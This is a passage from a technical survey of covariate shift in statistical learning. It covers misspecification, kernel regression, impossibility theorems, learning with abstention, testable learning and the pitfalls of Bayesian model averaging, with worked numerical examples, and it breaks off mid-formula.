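The evidence that weighting is optimal under misspecification is weaker. The paper's matching lower bound holds only for specially chosen input distributions and model classes, whereas its lower bound for well-specified models holds for any that meet the conditions. The paper attributes this difference to the difficulty of describing, in general, how a model class can fail to match the truth. Weighting also cannot reduce the error of the best model in the class. In the example with reversed shares, it finds the best line, but that line still has an error of 0.063.

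### How near is nearly well-specified?

Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified setting is increasingly relevant because modern models have enough parameters to represent almost any relation, which makes the problem "approximately" well-specified. Whether this is enough depends on whether a small misfit stays small when the inputs change.

In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) assume that the model class contains a predictor whose error is at most ε at every input, and that the density ratio is at most C. This predictor has a squared error of at most ε² on any target, but even with unlimited data, least squares may return another member of the class whose squared error on the target is almost Cε². They call this misspecification amplification.

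The proof needs only two candidate predictors. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the good predictor is off by 0.05 at every input, so its mean squared error is 0.0025 on any distribution. The bad one is perfect on 99% of the source and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Its source error is just under 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so least squares selects it. If the target consists entirely of inputs from that 1%, the bad predictor's error is almost 0.25, or nearly a hundred times that of the good predictor.

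The reply about large models therefore holds only if the misfit is small relative to the shift. With C = 100, least squares is guaranteed a squared target error of 0.0025 only if the class contains a predictor within 0.005 of the truth at every input, rather than within 0.05. A low average error on source data does not show that the class contains such a predictor, because the bad predictor's average error is just as low.

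Weighting would select the good predictor in this example, but it requires knowing the target. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which does not. It compares predictors in pairs and counts squared errors only at inputs where the two predictions differ by more than a threshold of at least 3ε. Each predictor's score is the largest amount by which its error exceeds another predictor's on those inputs, and the method picks the predictor with the lowest score. The two predictors in the example differ by only 0.05 on the common inputs, so the method ignores those inputs. The good predictor is far more accurate on the rare inputs, so the method selects it.

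They prove that with unlimited data the method's target error is at most a constant times ε², however large C is. The theorem covers finite model classes and bounded outcomes, though they expect it could be extended. For the argument about large models, it shows that near-correctness can be enough for safety under a shift, but only with a learning method suited to the purpose.

### Kernel regression: the truth in a very large class

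A rich class can also cause problems even when it contains the truth. In kernel regression, the learner chooses from a space of functions that may need infinitely many parameters, and a norm measures how complex each function is. Without a shift, two ways of controlling complexity work about equally well. Constrained least squares minimises the squared error among functions whose norm stays under a limit. Kernel ridge regression instead minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared norm.

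Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023) prove in *Optimally Tackling Covariate Shift in RKHS-Based Nonparametric Regression* that constrained least squares can perform much worse than unweighted ridge regression under covariate shift, even when the true function is among its candidates. They assume that the true function has a norm of 1 and set the constraint to exactly that limit. For one family of function spaces, they construct problems with n samples and density ratios up to B in which the worst-case target error of constrained least squares is at least of order B³/n². Unweighted ridge regression achieves (B/n)^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible for any method. If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), the lower bound for constrained least squares stays constant as n grows, while the rate for ridge regression shrinks as n^(−2/9), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

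They explain the failure geometrically. Constrained least squares finds the function within the complexity limit that is closest to the data, with errors weighted by source frequencies. That function can be very far from the one that is closest when errors are weighted by target frequencies. When outcomes are noisy, a function at the complexity limit may fit the common source inputs slightly better by fitting the rare ones much worse.

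Ridge regression avoids this if the learner chooses the penalty well. In Ma and colleagues' bound, the penalty contributes error proportional to λB, so the best λ is smaller when the shift is larger. For this family, multiplying B by 1,000 reduces the best λ by a factor of ten. In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 cases, the norm of the fitted function grew steadily with B and rose well above that of the true function. The learner has to allow functions more complex than the true one, and needs a rough idea of the size of the shift to decide how much more complexity to allow.

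This does not contradict the theorem about maximum likelihood, although constrained least squares is a form of maximum likelihood when the noise is normal. Ge and colleagues fix the number of parameters, leave their values unbounded, and let n grow. Ma and colleagues consider infinitely many parameters, a truth on the boundary of the class, and shifts that may grow with the sample size. For a model with a finite number D of parameters, their error rate for ridge regression is of order BD/n, which falls with n at the usual rate.

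Ma and colleagues find a use for weighting when the model is right, so the advice to weight only misspecified models does not carry over to every large class. If the density ratio has no upper limit but its mean square is at most V², their proof for unweighted ridge regression no longer works. They instead weight each case by its density ratio, cap the weights at V√n, and show that the result is close to optimal. With V² = 4 and 10,000 cases, the cap is 200.

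When the true function lies outside the class, the case for weighting is clearer. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 result in which unweighted ridge regression fails to converge to the closest function in the class, so weighting is necessary. The paper itself studies how to reduce computing time. Exact kernel regression on n training inputs takes time proportional to n³, so the paper builds the fitted function from a random subset of m inputs, which takes time proportional to m³ + m²n. For n = 100,000 and m = 1,000, this is about 10,000 times faster. The smaller set of functions may exclude the truth even if the full space contains it. The paper proves that, with suitable weights and a large enough m, the faster method still reaches the best known error rates.

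### What happens as models grow

Amortila and Ma built their worst cases to make a method fail, so average behaviour may be better. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) calculates average behaviour for random-feature regression, a simplified neural network with one hidden layer. The weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, and the learner fits only the weights from that layer to the output. Adding hidden units makes the model larger.

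They begin with ordinary linear regression, where the source inputs have variance λᵢ in direction i and the target inputs have variance rᵢ. With m cases, k inputs and noise variance s², the expected target error, leaving out the noise in the new outcomes, is:

s² / (m − k − 1) × Σᵢ rᵢ/λᵢ

The sum of the ratios of target variance to source variance is the trace from Ge and colleagues in another form. Suppose two directions have source variances 2 and 0.5. Without a shift, the sum is 2. If the target swaps the two variances, the sum rises to 4.25, because the target now varies most in the direction where the source gave the least information. If the target variances are 2.4 and 0.1, the sum falls to 1.4. The total variance is 2.5 in all three cases, so whether a shift harms or helps depends on which direction gains variance.

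Tripuraneni and colleagues extend this to random features, for normally distributed inputs and in the limit where the numbers of cases, input variables and hidden units all grow in proportion. They call a shift "hard" if it moves variance towards directions in which the source varied little, and "easy" if it does the opposite. If the overall scale of the inputs is fixed and the outcomes have little noise, the error rises as shifts get harder. With a lot of noise, the error can instead rise as shifts get easier, as it did in one of their examples, where the noise variance was 4 and the limit in their theorem was about 0.36.

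Larger models did better in this setting. Once there are more hidden units than training cases, adding more never increases the error or widens the gap between a harder shift and an easier one, at least without a ridge penalty. As the model grows, its error on shifted data also follows a straight line when plotted against its error on unshifted data, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Published results for image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show a similar pattern. A gain of one percentage point on the original test set went with a gain of about 1.37 points on greyscale images and 0.95 points on images that human annotators readily agreed on.

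These results support part of the argument for large models. In the random-feature setting, a shift harms larger models less, but their error under a hard shift is still higher than their error without a shift. The calculation also covers only changes in the variances of the inputs, so it leaves out a target distribution concentrated on a rare group where the model is wrong.

The maximum likelihood theorem is also hard to apply to large models, because it requires many more cases than parameters and a training loss with a single minimum. A model with more parameters than cases usually violates both conditions. Suppose a learner fits a polynomial of degree ten to five noise-free points from the parabola on [0, 1]. The class contains the truth, but infinitely many of its members pass through all five points. The training method determines which of these the learner gets, and they can differ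 enormously on [1, 2].

Weighting cannot help choose between predictors that have zero loss on every training example, because multiplying those losses by weights leaves them at zero. Ge and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Zhai and co-authors that, for linear models with more parameters than training examples, a broad family of reweighting methods ends at the same solution as unweighted training once the training error reaches zero. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication project, reports similar results for neural networks trained on two-dimensional toy data and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Weighting had a marked effect early in training, but the effect faded as training went on. The image experiments tested label shift, so they are only indirect evidence about covariate shift.

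## Inputs that training never covered

A polynomial of degree ten has eleven coefficients, so five points do not determine it, but eleven distinct noise-free points do. But some gaps in the training data remain however many cases the learner collects. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained to recognise abnormal lung scans on images taken before 2019. The system may miss the abnormalities caused by COVID-19, and more scans from the same years would not help.

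Suppose that two hypotheses f and g in the learner's class agree at every source input but disagree at some target inputs. Both give the source data the same probability, so those data can't favour f over g, and a Bayesian learner's odds between them don't change. Target inputs without outcomes don't help either, because they can show where f and g disagree but not which one is right. Realizability guarantees that the class contains the true hypothesis, but other hypotheses in the class may fit the source data equally well.

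Whether such a pair exists depends on the class. The quadratics in the previous section contain none, because noise-free data from [0, 1] also determine the outcomes on [1, 2]. A class at the other extreme allows either of two outcomes at each input, regardless of the outcomes at other inputs. If ten target inputs never occur in the source, 1,024 hypotheses in this class fit the source perfectly, and any set of predictions for those ten inputs is wrong on an average of five across these hypotheses. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, a 2024 study of nearest-neighbour regression, makes the same point about source and target distributions with no inputs in common, where the target risk stays above a positive constant however large the source sample is.

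Many classes lie between these extremes. A threshold rule, for example, predicts 1 below a cut-off on a line and 0 above it. If the source covers inputs from 0 to 0.5 and the outcome is always 1, the cut-off may be anywhere above 0.5. If the outcome instead changes from 1 to 0 at 0.3, the source data determine the cut-off and so every outcome on the line. The same gap in coverage is therefore harmful only in the first case.

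### What rare inputs cost

An input that is rare in the source, rather than absent, gives the learner a chance to find its mistakes, but it may take a lot of data. Suppose that the true function f is in the class and makes no errors on either distribution, and that the density ratio w(x) is never more than B. For any hypothesis h:

R_T(h) = Σₓ p_T(x) 1[h(x) ≠ f(x)] = Σₓ p_S(x) w(x) 1[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ B · R_S(h)

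where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The target error is therefore at most B times the source error. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, concludes that any method that can make the source error arbitrarily small also learns the target, without any target data. He also notes that the bound may become meaningless if the error cannot approach zero. With B = 500 and a source error stuck at 1%, for example, it only says that the target error is at most 500%.

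To turn the bound into a sample size, take a class of N hypotheses and a learner that picks any member with no errors on n independent source cases. A hypothesis with source error above ε gets all n cases right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that any such hypothesis survives is then at most N e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives:

n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

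With N = 2²⁰ and 95% confidence, the numerator is 13.86 + 3.00 = 16.86. Without a shift, getting the error down to 1% therefore takes about 1,700 cases. If the ratio can reach 500, the source error must be below 0.01/500 = 0.00002, which takes about 843,000 cases.

Some problems do require large samples. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) considers a learner that only needs to estimate the average of a bounded function over the target inputs. If the density ratio exceeds 500 on 2% of the target, an estimate accurate to within 0.01 requires on the order of 500/0.01 = 50,000 source cases, even if the learner knows both input distributions exactly. The inputs in that 2% make up less than 0.004% of the source, so a sample of 25,000 contains fewer than one of them on average.

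### Structure that lowers the cost

The bound B · R_S(h) covers the worst case, in which all of a hypothesis's mistakes fall where the density ratio is highest. The hypothesis class may make this impossible. Suppose the class consists of 2²⁰ evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, and the target inputs are uniform on that interval. The source puts 99.84% of its inputs evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and spreads the other 0.16% evenly over the rest. Outside the middle fifth, the density ratio is 0.8/0.0016 = 500, so the bound again requires 843,000 cases.

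But if the true cut-off is 0.5, a slightly wrong cut-off makes mistakes only near 0.5, where source inputs are five times as dense as target inputs. A source error of 5% then means a target error of 1%, and about 340 cases are enough. Source cases are more useful here than the same number of labelled target cases. If the true cut-off is 0.9, the full ratio of 500 applies, and the learner needs about 50,000 source cases to get one between 0.89 and 0.9.

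The transfer exponent is a general measure of this kind of structure. It is a number ρ for which some constant C satisfies, for every hypothesis in the class:

excess target risk ≤ C · (excess source risk)^(1/ρ)

According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), n source cases contribute about as much as n^(1/ρ) target cases. With ρ = 2, 10,000 source cases contribute about as much as 100 target cases, and with ρ below 1, source cases can contribute more than target cases. *Help Me Help You* (2024) points out that the density-ratio bound is the special case where ρ = 1 and C is the largest ratio. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) argues that standard distances between distributions can make transfer look impossible when it is not. For smooth parametric models, the Fisher-information rate in the previous section plays a similar role.

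A learner that can request some target outcomes may not need to know the exponent in advance. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) uses a related exponent for nearest-neighbour classification and describes a procedure that adapts to the exponent's unknown value and requests target outcomes only when they would help.

### The impossibility theorems

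In domain adaptation, the learner has source cases with outcomes and target inputs without them, and must answer at every target input. An earlier theorem had shown that two conditions are enough for this. One is that a single hypothesis does well on both distributions, so that this quantity is small:

λ = minₕ [R_S(h) + R_T(h)]

The other is that the source and target inputs look alike to the class. For any two hypotheses, the set of inputs on which they disagree must have nearly the same probability under both distributions. If d is the largest difference between these probabilities, every hypothesis satisfies:

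R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d + λ

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether covariate shift could replace either condition. They proved that it cannot.

Their first theorem assumes covariate shift and a small λ, but lets the input distributions differ. It applies to any class, such as thresholds, that has at least three distinct regions of "1" predictions on some set of inputs, each nested inside the next. For every ε > 0, they construct a source and a target input distribution on which every learner can fail, whatever the sample size. For each learner and sample size, some outcome function consistent with covariate shift and λ ≤ ε gives a target error of at least one half, with probability at least one half.

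The second theorem assumes covariate shift and a small d, but allows λ to be large. It reaches the same conclusion for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can assign outcomes in every possible way. Thresholds, for example, have a VC dimension of 1.

A version of their example illustrates the second theorem. Let the source be the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all with outcome 0, and the target the even numbers from 0 to 1,998, all with outcome 1. No input occurs in both, so covariate shift holds trivially. Any interval contains almost equal shares of the two, so d is 0.001. Each has a threshold that predicts it perfectly, but any threshold with no source errors is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target.

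If one hypothesis is correct on both distributions, λ is zero and this example is impossible. If d is also small, any hypothesis that fits the source well also does well on the target, so the second theorem does not hold under this form of realizability. The theorem does show that the same hypothesis must be correct on both distributions, since having a different correct hypothesis for each is not enough.

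The first theorem does survive. Take two of the nested hypotheses that agree at an input a and disagree at an input b. If the source contains only a and the target only b, both hypotheses fit the source perfectly and λ is zero whichever is true, so the learner can only guess at b. This argument requires that b never occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues remark that giving every input a very small weight would leave their examples essentially unchanged. In a realizable problem, however, that weight eventually lets the learner find the true hypothesis, although if b has a weight of one in a million, it takes about a million source cases to see b once.

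Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved another negative result, in which the source does cover the target. They assume covariate shift, a density ratio of at most 2, and a known class with VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for the target. The class may be wrong on the source. For some such class on a finite set of M possible inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε with probability 1 − δ if the total number of source and target cases is below:

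√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) M)

With 60 yes-or-no features, M is 2⁶⁰, and reaching an error of 1% with 95% confidence takes at least a billion cases. Most of these can be unlabelled target inputs. Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings, a learner with enough unlabelled target inputs needs only about as many labelled source cases as in ordinary learning.

This result also depends on every rule in the class making some error on the source. If the class contains a perfect rule for the source, the density-ratio bound applies with B = 2, and the learner needs only twice as many source cases as it would without a shift. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) makes a similar objection to a hardness proof by Ben-David and co-authors, saying that the proof has no implications for problems a learner could solve efficiently without the shift.

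A bound on the density ratio is a strong assumption. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) says that the source typically does not cover the target in many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Smoothness can partly replace such a bound. Ben-David describes a guarantee for predicting that each target input has the same outcome as its nearest source case. It requires only that the source give enough weight to regions, rather than to single inputs, and that the probability of each outcome change slowly across most of the input space. But the main error term shrinks like m^(−1/(k+1)) for m source cases and k input variables. With ten variables, halving this term takes 2,048 times as many cases.

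### Refusing some of the inputs

All these negative results are for learners that must answer at every target input. Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner abstain. Their model, called PQ learning after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q, assumes that one function from a class of VC dimension d gives the outcomes under both distributions. The learner receives n source cases with outcomes and n target inputs without them. P and Q may differ in any way.

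Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier h to the source cases.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every source case but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining target inputs, the true function would qualify in step 2, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a source input from its sample, so it rejects few new inputs from the source. In the threshold example where the source covers 0 to 0.5 and the outcome is always 1, suppose h predicts 1 everywhere and the target is uniform from 0 to 1. A threshold just above the largest source input agrees with h on every source case but disagrees on about half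 of the target, so Rejectron answers 1 below about 0.5 and declines to answer above it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of the source and answers at most a share 2ε* of the target wrongly, where:

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

The second share is a fraction of all target cases, including those the learner rejects. If the learner rejects 90% of target cases and gives wrong answers on 1% of all target cases, then 10% of its answers are wrong.

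This guarantee requires more data than ordinary learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching 1% error with d = 10 takes about d/ε = 1,000 cases without a shift, but d/ε² = 100,000 under PQ learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no method can improve on this rate. A learner that answers every input under a density ratio of 500 would need about 500d/ε = 500,000 cases. A learner that abstains can therefore need less data, but it may refuse all the rare inputs.

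The rejection rate on the target has no fixed limit, and if source and target share no inputs, the learner may reject everything. Where the density ratio is at most Λ, the rejection rate on the target is at most Λ times the rate on the source. For example, if the learner rejects 0.1% of the source and the ratio is at most 10 in some region, rejected inputs in that region make up at most 1% of the target.

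The learner also needs a batch of target inputs before it decides what to reject. Seeing the batch protects it against an adversary who finds one of its mistakes and submits it a thousand times, because the repeated input produces a large disagreement in step 2. A method that chose its refusals without seeing the target inputs could get all thousand wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwritten letters, training only on lower-case ones. In one test they repeated a classifier's errors in the target, and in another they mixed in capitals. A variant of Rejectron that ignores the source outcomes kept high accuracy in both tests, and rejected mostly the repeated errors in the first and the capitals in the second.

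The paper recommends against using the method where uneven rejections would themselves be harmful. For example, a gender classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces might reject mainly dark-skinned people. In that case, the paper recommends collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

PQ guarantees also weaken quickly when realizability fails. If the best classifier in the class errs on a share η of both distributions, no method can guarantee errors and rejections below order √η, which is about 10% when η = 1%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that trades errors against rejections. If the best classifier errs on 1% of the source and never on the target, the guarantee allows wrong answers on up to 20% of the target when the learner may reject 10% of the source, and on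 up to 4% when it may reject half of it.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to imitation, where a learner copies an expert's sequence of actions and may stop partway.

### Rejecting the whole target

Rejectron relies on finding the classifier with the fewest errors on a given sample, which can be computationally intractable even for simple classes. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) give the learner a coarser choice, to accept or reject the whole target. In the realizable version, they assume that one function in the class gives all the outcomes and that the source inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution, but they assume nothing about the target inputs. With high probability, the learner's error on the target is at most ε if it accepts, and it must accept if the source and target inputs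 have the same distribution.

Testing directly whether the source and target distributions match could take a number of samples exponential in the number of input variables. The paper's main method checks only averages of low-degree products of the inputs, such as x₁² or x₁x₂. If these averages differ noticeably between source and target, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a low-degree polynomial to the source outcomes and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction.

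This works for classes in which the true function always lies between two low-degree polynomials whose mean squared gap on the source is small. The squared gap is a polynomial, so its average on the target depends only on quantities the learner has checked. The true function then stays between the two polynomials on the target too, and the fitted polynomial stays close to it.

The learner is required to accept only when the source and target distributions are identical, so it may reject a harmless shift. In the earlier example with a cut-off at 0.5, it could reject a target on which its error would have been 1%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a version of the learner that must also accept targets close to the source.

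Certifying the answer can also be far slower than finding it. A function of d yes-or-no features is monotone if changing a feature from no to yes never changes the outcome from 1 to 0. Ordinary learning of monotone functions takes time that grows roughly like 2^√d. Klivans and colleagues prove that testable learning takes time with an exponent of order d instead of √d. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means about 10³⁰ steps instead of about a thousand.

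*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) later extended the method to regression, including neural networks of any fixed depth whose activation functions have bounded slope. If the source inputs are bounded, the running times match the best known for learning without a shift.

The assumption about the source inputs is hard to remove. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an efficient testable learner that works for every source distribution can be converted into an efficient PQ learner. When the testable learner rejects, it has distinguished the source sample from the target sample, and the conversion uses repeated rejections to find the regions where target inputs greatly outnumber source inputs. Testable learning of halfspaces, which classify inputs by the side of a flat boundary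 they fall on, is therefore at least as hard for every source distribution as PQ learning, and so at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. A learner avoids this difficulty for halfspaces if, before it sees the target, it can ask for the outcomes of inputs it chooses.

Stavropoulos found a stricter condition for accepting a target, which also applies when no hypothesis is perfect. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) requires that every hypothesis f in the class satisfy:

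P_T(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ R_S(f) + ε

The learner can check this without target outcomes. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with f plus the target error of f, so taking f to be the best joint hypothesis gives R_T(h) ≤ λ + ε. The earlier guarantee also included the lowest source error in the class. If nothing has shifted and the best hypothesis errs on 5% of cases, λ is 10%, so the earlier guarantee bounds the error at 15% plus ε and the new one at 10% plus ε.

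In a realizable problem, R_S(f) is zero for every hypothesis f that fits the source perfectly, so h can disagree with each of them on at most a share ε of the target. If two such hypotheses, f and g, disagree with each other on more than 2ε of the target, no h satisfies the condition, and the learner has to reject.

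## What a Bayesian learner is guaranteed

When two hypotheses fit the source data equally well but disagree about the target, a Bayesian learner averages their predictions rather than rejecting the target or committing to one hypothesis. Under certain assumptions, its forecast at an input x does not depend on how common x is in the source or the target.

### Why the input distribution cancels

Let a parameter φ describe the distribution of the inputs, and a parameter θ the relation between input and outcome:

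p(x, y | φ, θ) = p(x|φ) p(y|x, θ)

Suppose that the learner's priors on φ and θ are independent. After n independent cases, Bayes' rule gives:

p(φ, θ | D) ∝ [p(φ) Πᵢ p(xᵢ|φ)] × [p(θ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ)]

The left bracket does not contain θ. Summing over φ turns it into a constant, which disappears when the learner scales the probabilities to add up to 1:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ)

The target inputs have a distribution of their own. If the learner considers that distribution independent of θ too, a new input x carries no information about θ, and the forecast is:

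p(y|x, D) = Σ_θ p(θ|D) p(y|x, θ)

Neither input distribution appears in this formula. The source inputs still matter, because they determine which outcomes the learner sees, but a case counts the same whether its input was common or rare. Importance weighting would therefore distort the posterior. Giving a case a weight of 9 treats its outcome as if it had occurred nine times.

The assumption that φ and θ are independent often fails when the outcome causes the input. In the earlier example, 90% of pneumonia patients cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that 1% or 20% of patients have pneumonia. The share of patients who cough is then either 10.8% or 26%. If 13 of the 50 people in the waiting room cough, the odds in favor of the 20% pneumonia rate rise from even to about 91 to 1 before the doctor has diagnosed anyone, and the forecast probability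 that a coughing patient has pneumonia becomes about 69%. A doctor who assumed independence would learn nothing from the waiting room and would forecast 39%.

### A guarantee relative to the prior

Let L_θ(x, z) be the expected loss of predicting z at x if θ is true. At each input, the learner picks the z that minimises the posterior average of L_θ(x, z). For any input distribution q that does not depend on θ, the resulting rule h also minimises:

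Σ_θ p(θ|D) Σₓ q(x) L_θ(x, h(x))

The order of the two sums does not matter, so the learner can minimize expected loss at each input separately. The proof is then the same as the earlier one for the Bayes predictor, with the learner's p(y|x, D) in place of the true p(y|x). Given the learner's prior and data, no rule has a lower expected loss on the target than the learner's. But this expected loss is an average over θ, so another rule may have a lower loss at the true θ.

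Suppose that two hypotheses, A and B, agree everywhere except at x = 7, where the outcome is 1 under A and 0 under B. No source case had this input, and the posterior weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The learner gives y = 1 a probability of 90% at x = 7, and expects a log loss there of 0.9 ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 ln(1/0.1) = 0.33. If B is true, the loss is ln 10 = 2.30. A target made up entirely of 7s then costs the learner 2.30 on every case for as long as it sees no outcomes. (If it does see them, the first one settles the question, and the mixture bound limits the total loss.)

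A shift can also change how far the actual error rate is likely to be from the rate the learner expects. Suppose the outcome at each of 100 unfamiliar inputs is fixed but unknown, and the learner has an independent 90% chance of being right about each. If the target is spread evenly over the 100 inputs, the learner expects an error rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the target consists of only one of them, the expected error rate is still 10%, but the actual rate will be either 0% or 100%.

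### Questions from someone who knows the answer

The guarantee requires q to be the same whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose instead that an opponent knows the truth and asks about x = 7 only if B holds. Under zero-one loss the learner predicts 1 at x = 7 with 90% confidence, because A has most of the weight. This prediction is wrong every time the opponent asks for it, even though p(y|x) never changes.

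By the learner's own probabilities, B holds one time in ten, so the opponent can make it err at x = 7 at most that often. But the opponent can avoid asking about x = 7 the other nine times, when the learner would have been right. This matters if only the requested predictions have consequences. For example, someone who offers the learner an even bet on x = 7 only when B holds will win every bet.

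The remedy is to treat the question as evidence. If q_θ(x) is the probability that the questioner asks about x when θ is true, Bayes' rule gives:

p(θ | D, x) ∝ p(θ|D) q_θ(x)

When q_θ(x) is the same for every θ, it cancels and the ordinary forecast returns. Otherwise, the question changes the weights of A and B:

| How much likelier a question about x = 7 is under B than under A | Probability of B after the question |
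|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 50% |
| 81 times | 90% |
| Possible only under B | 100% |

The learner may not know who is asking. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to facing the informed opponent and a 99% probability to facing a neutral questioner, who picks one of 1,000 inputs at random. A question about x = 7 then has probability 0.00099 under A and 0.01099 under B, about 11 times as high. Being asked this question raises the learner's probability of B to 55%, so it should now predict 0. A 1% suspicion has this much effect because a neutral questioner would rarely ask about that input. But if the questioner is in fact neutral, the new prediction has a 90% chance of being wrong.

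An opponent who expects the learner to reason this way can hide which hypothesis holds by sometimes asking about x = 7 when A holds. If the opponent always asks about it when B holds and asks with probability 1/9 when A holds, the question leaves the two hypotheses equally likely and the learner can only guess. Someone who chooses which outcomes the learner sees can influence its beliefs in a similar way.

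### Weights that the data leave at the prior

A Bayesian forecast can do badly on unfamiliar inputs even without an opponent. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied Bayesian neural networks, which have a prior over the network's weights and average their predictions over the posterior. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow simulation method that approximates it closely. They compared the averaged predictions with those of the maximum a posteriori (MAP) network, which uses the single set of weights with the highest posterior density. Standard training aims to find such a network.

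Their most striking example comes from an earlier study that used a ResNet-20 network and CIFAR-10 images. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, while the MAP network was 69% accurate.

For the new study, Izmailov and colleagues trained smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on corrupted images and images from related collections. The Bayesian average did well on ordinary images but was often less accurate than a single MAP network on corrupted ones. With fog or altered brightness, one Bayesian version of a convolutional network for digits did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten MAP networks stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions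 of this network were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP network. The average was most robust when the digits were rotated, sheared, scaled or moved. It was also more accurate than the MAP network, though not the ensemble, when the networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified images from another collection, STL-10.

Izmailov and colleagues trace the failures to weights that the training data do not constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so their value is zero. In a fully connected network, each first-layer weight for such a pixel multiplies zero in every training image, so it does not affect the fit. If its prior is independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose this prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If noise gives the pixel a value of 3 in a test image, the pixel adds 3w to the input of a hidden unit, where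 w is the weight, and this term has variance 9. The MAP weight is zero, the peak of the prior, so the pixel does not affect the MAP network's predictions.

In a linear regression, the extra variance leaves the mean prediction unchanged, because positive and negative values of w cancel. In a logistic classifier, it lowers the confidence but doesn't change the most probable answer. For example, a probability of 88% based on the familiar pixels falls to about 72% after averaging over w. With a hidden layer, the answer itself can change. A common type of hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the familiar pixels contribute a total input of zero, the unit outputs zero in the MAP network, but its average output over the posterior is 3/√(2π), or about 1.2, so the later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

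The same thing happens when features vary in training but always obey a linear relation. If two pixels always have equal values, the data inform only the sum of their weights, not the difference. With N(0, 1) priors, a test image in which the two pixels differ by 3 adds a variance of 4.5. Random noise breaks many such relations, whereas rotating or moving a digit tends to preserve them. This fits the pattern of results. In a direct test, Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The MAP network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian average was not. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust.

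### Is the prior to blame?

This result is evidence against the prior rather than against Bayesian averaging. If the weight of a corner pixel were a random draw from N(0, 1), the pixel would often matter, and the averaged forecast would be the best one. But people who add noise to an image know that the noise does not change the digit, and the prior omits this knowledge. The MAP network did better because its prior happened to peak at zero, the right weight for an irrelevant pixel. With a prior that peaked at 1, the MAP network would have added 3 to the hidden unit's input.

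Results from cruder methods support this reading. Deep ensembles and some other common approximations to Bayesian averaging predict better on corrupted images than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does, and Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to their closeness to MAP. Approximating the posterior more accurately made the predictions worse, as one would expect if the exact posterior predicts poorly on these images. The model class contained the MAP network, so it was not the cause of the poor predictions.

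The result is still a serious criticism of Bayesian neural networks as people use them. Independent normal priors are common, and it is hard to say what a prior over a network's weights implies about images unlike those in training. Switching to a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, did not solve the problem.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that they call EmpCov:

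N(0, αΣ + εI)

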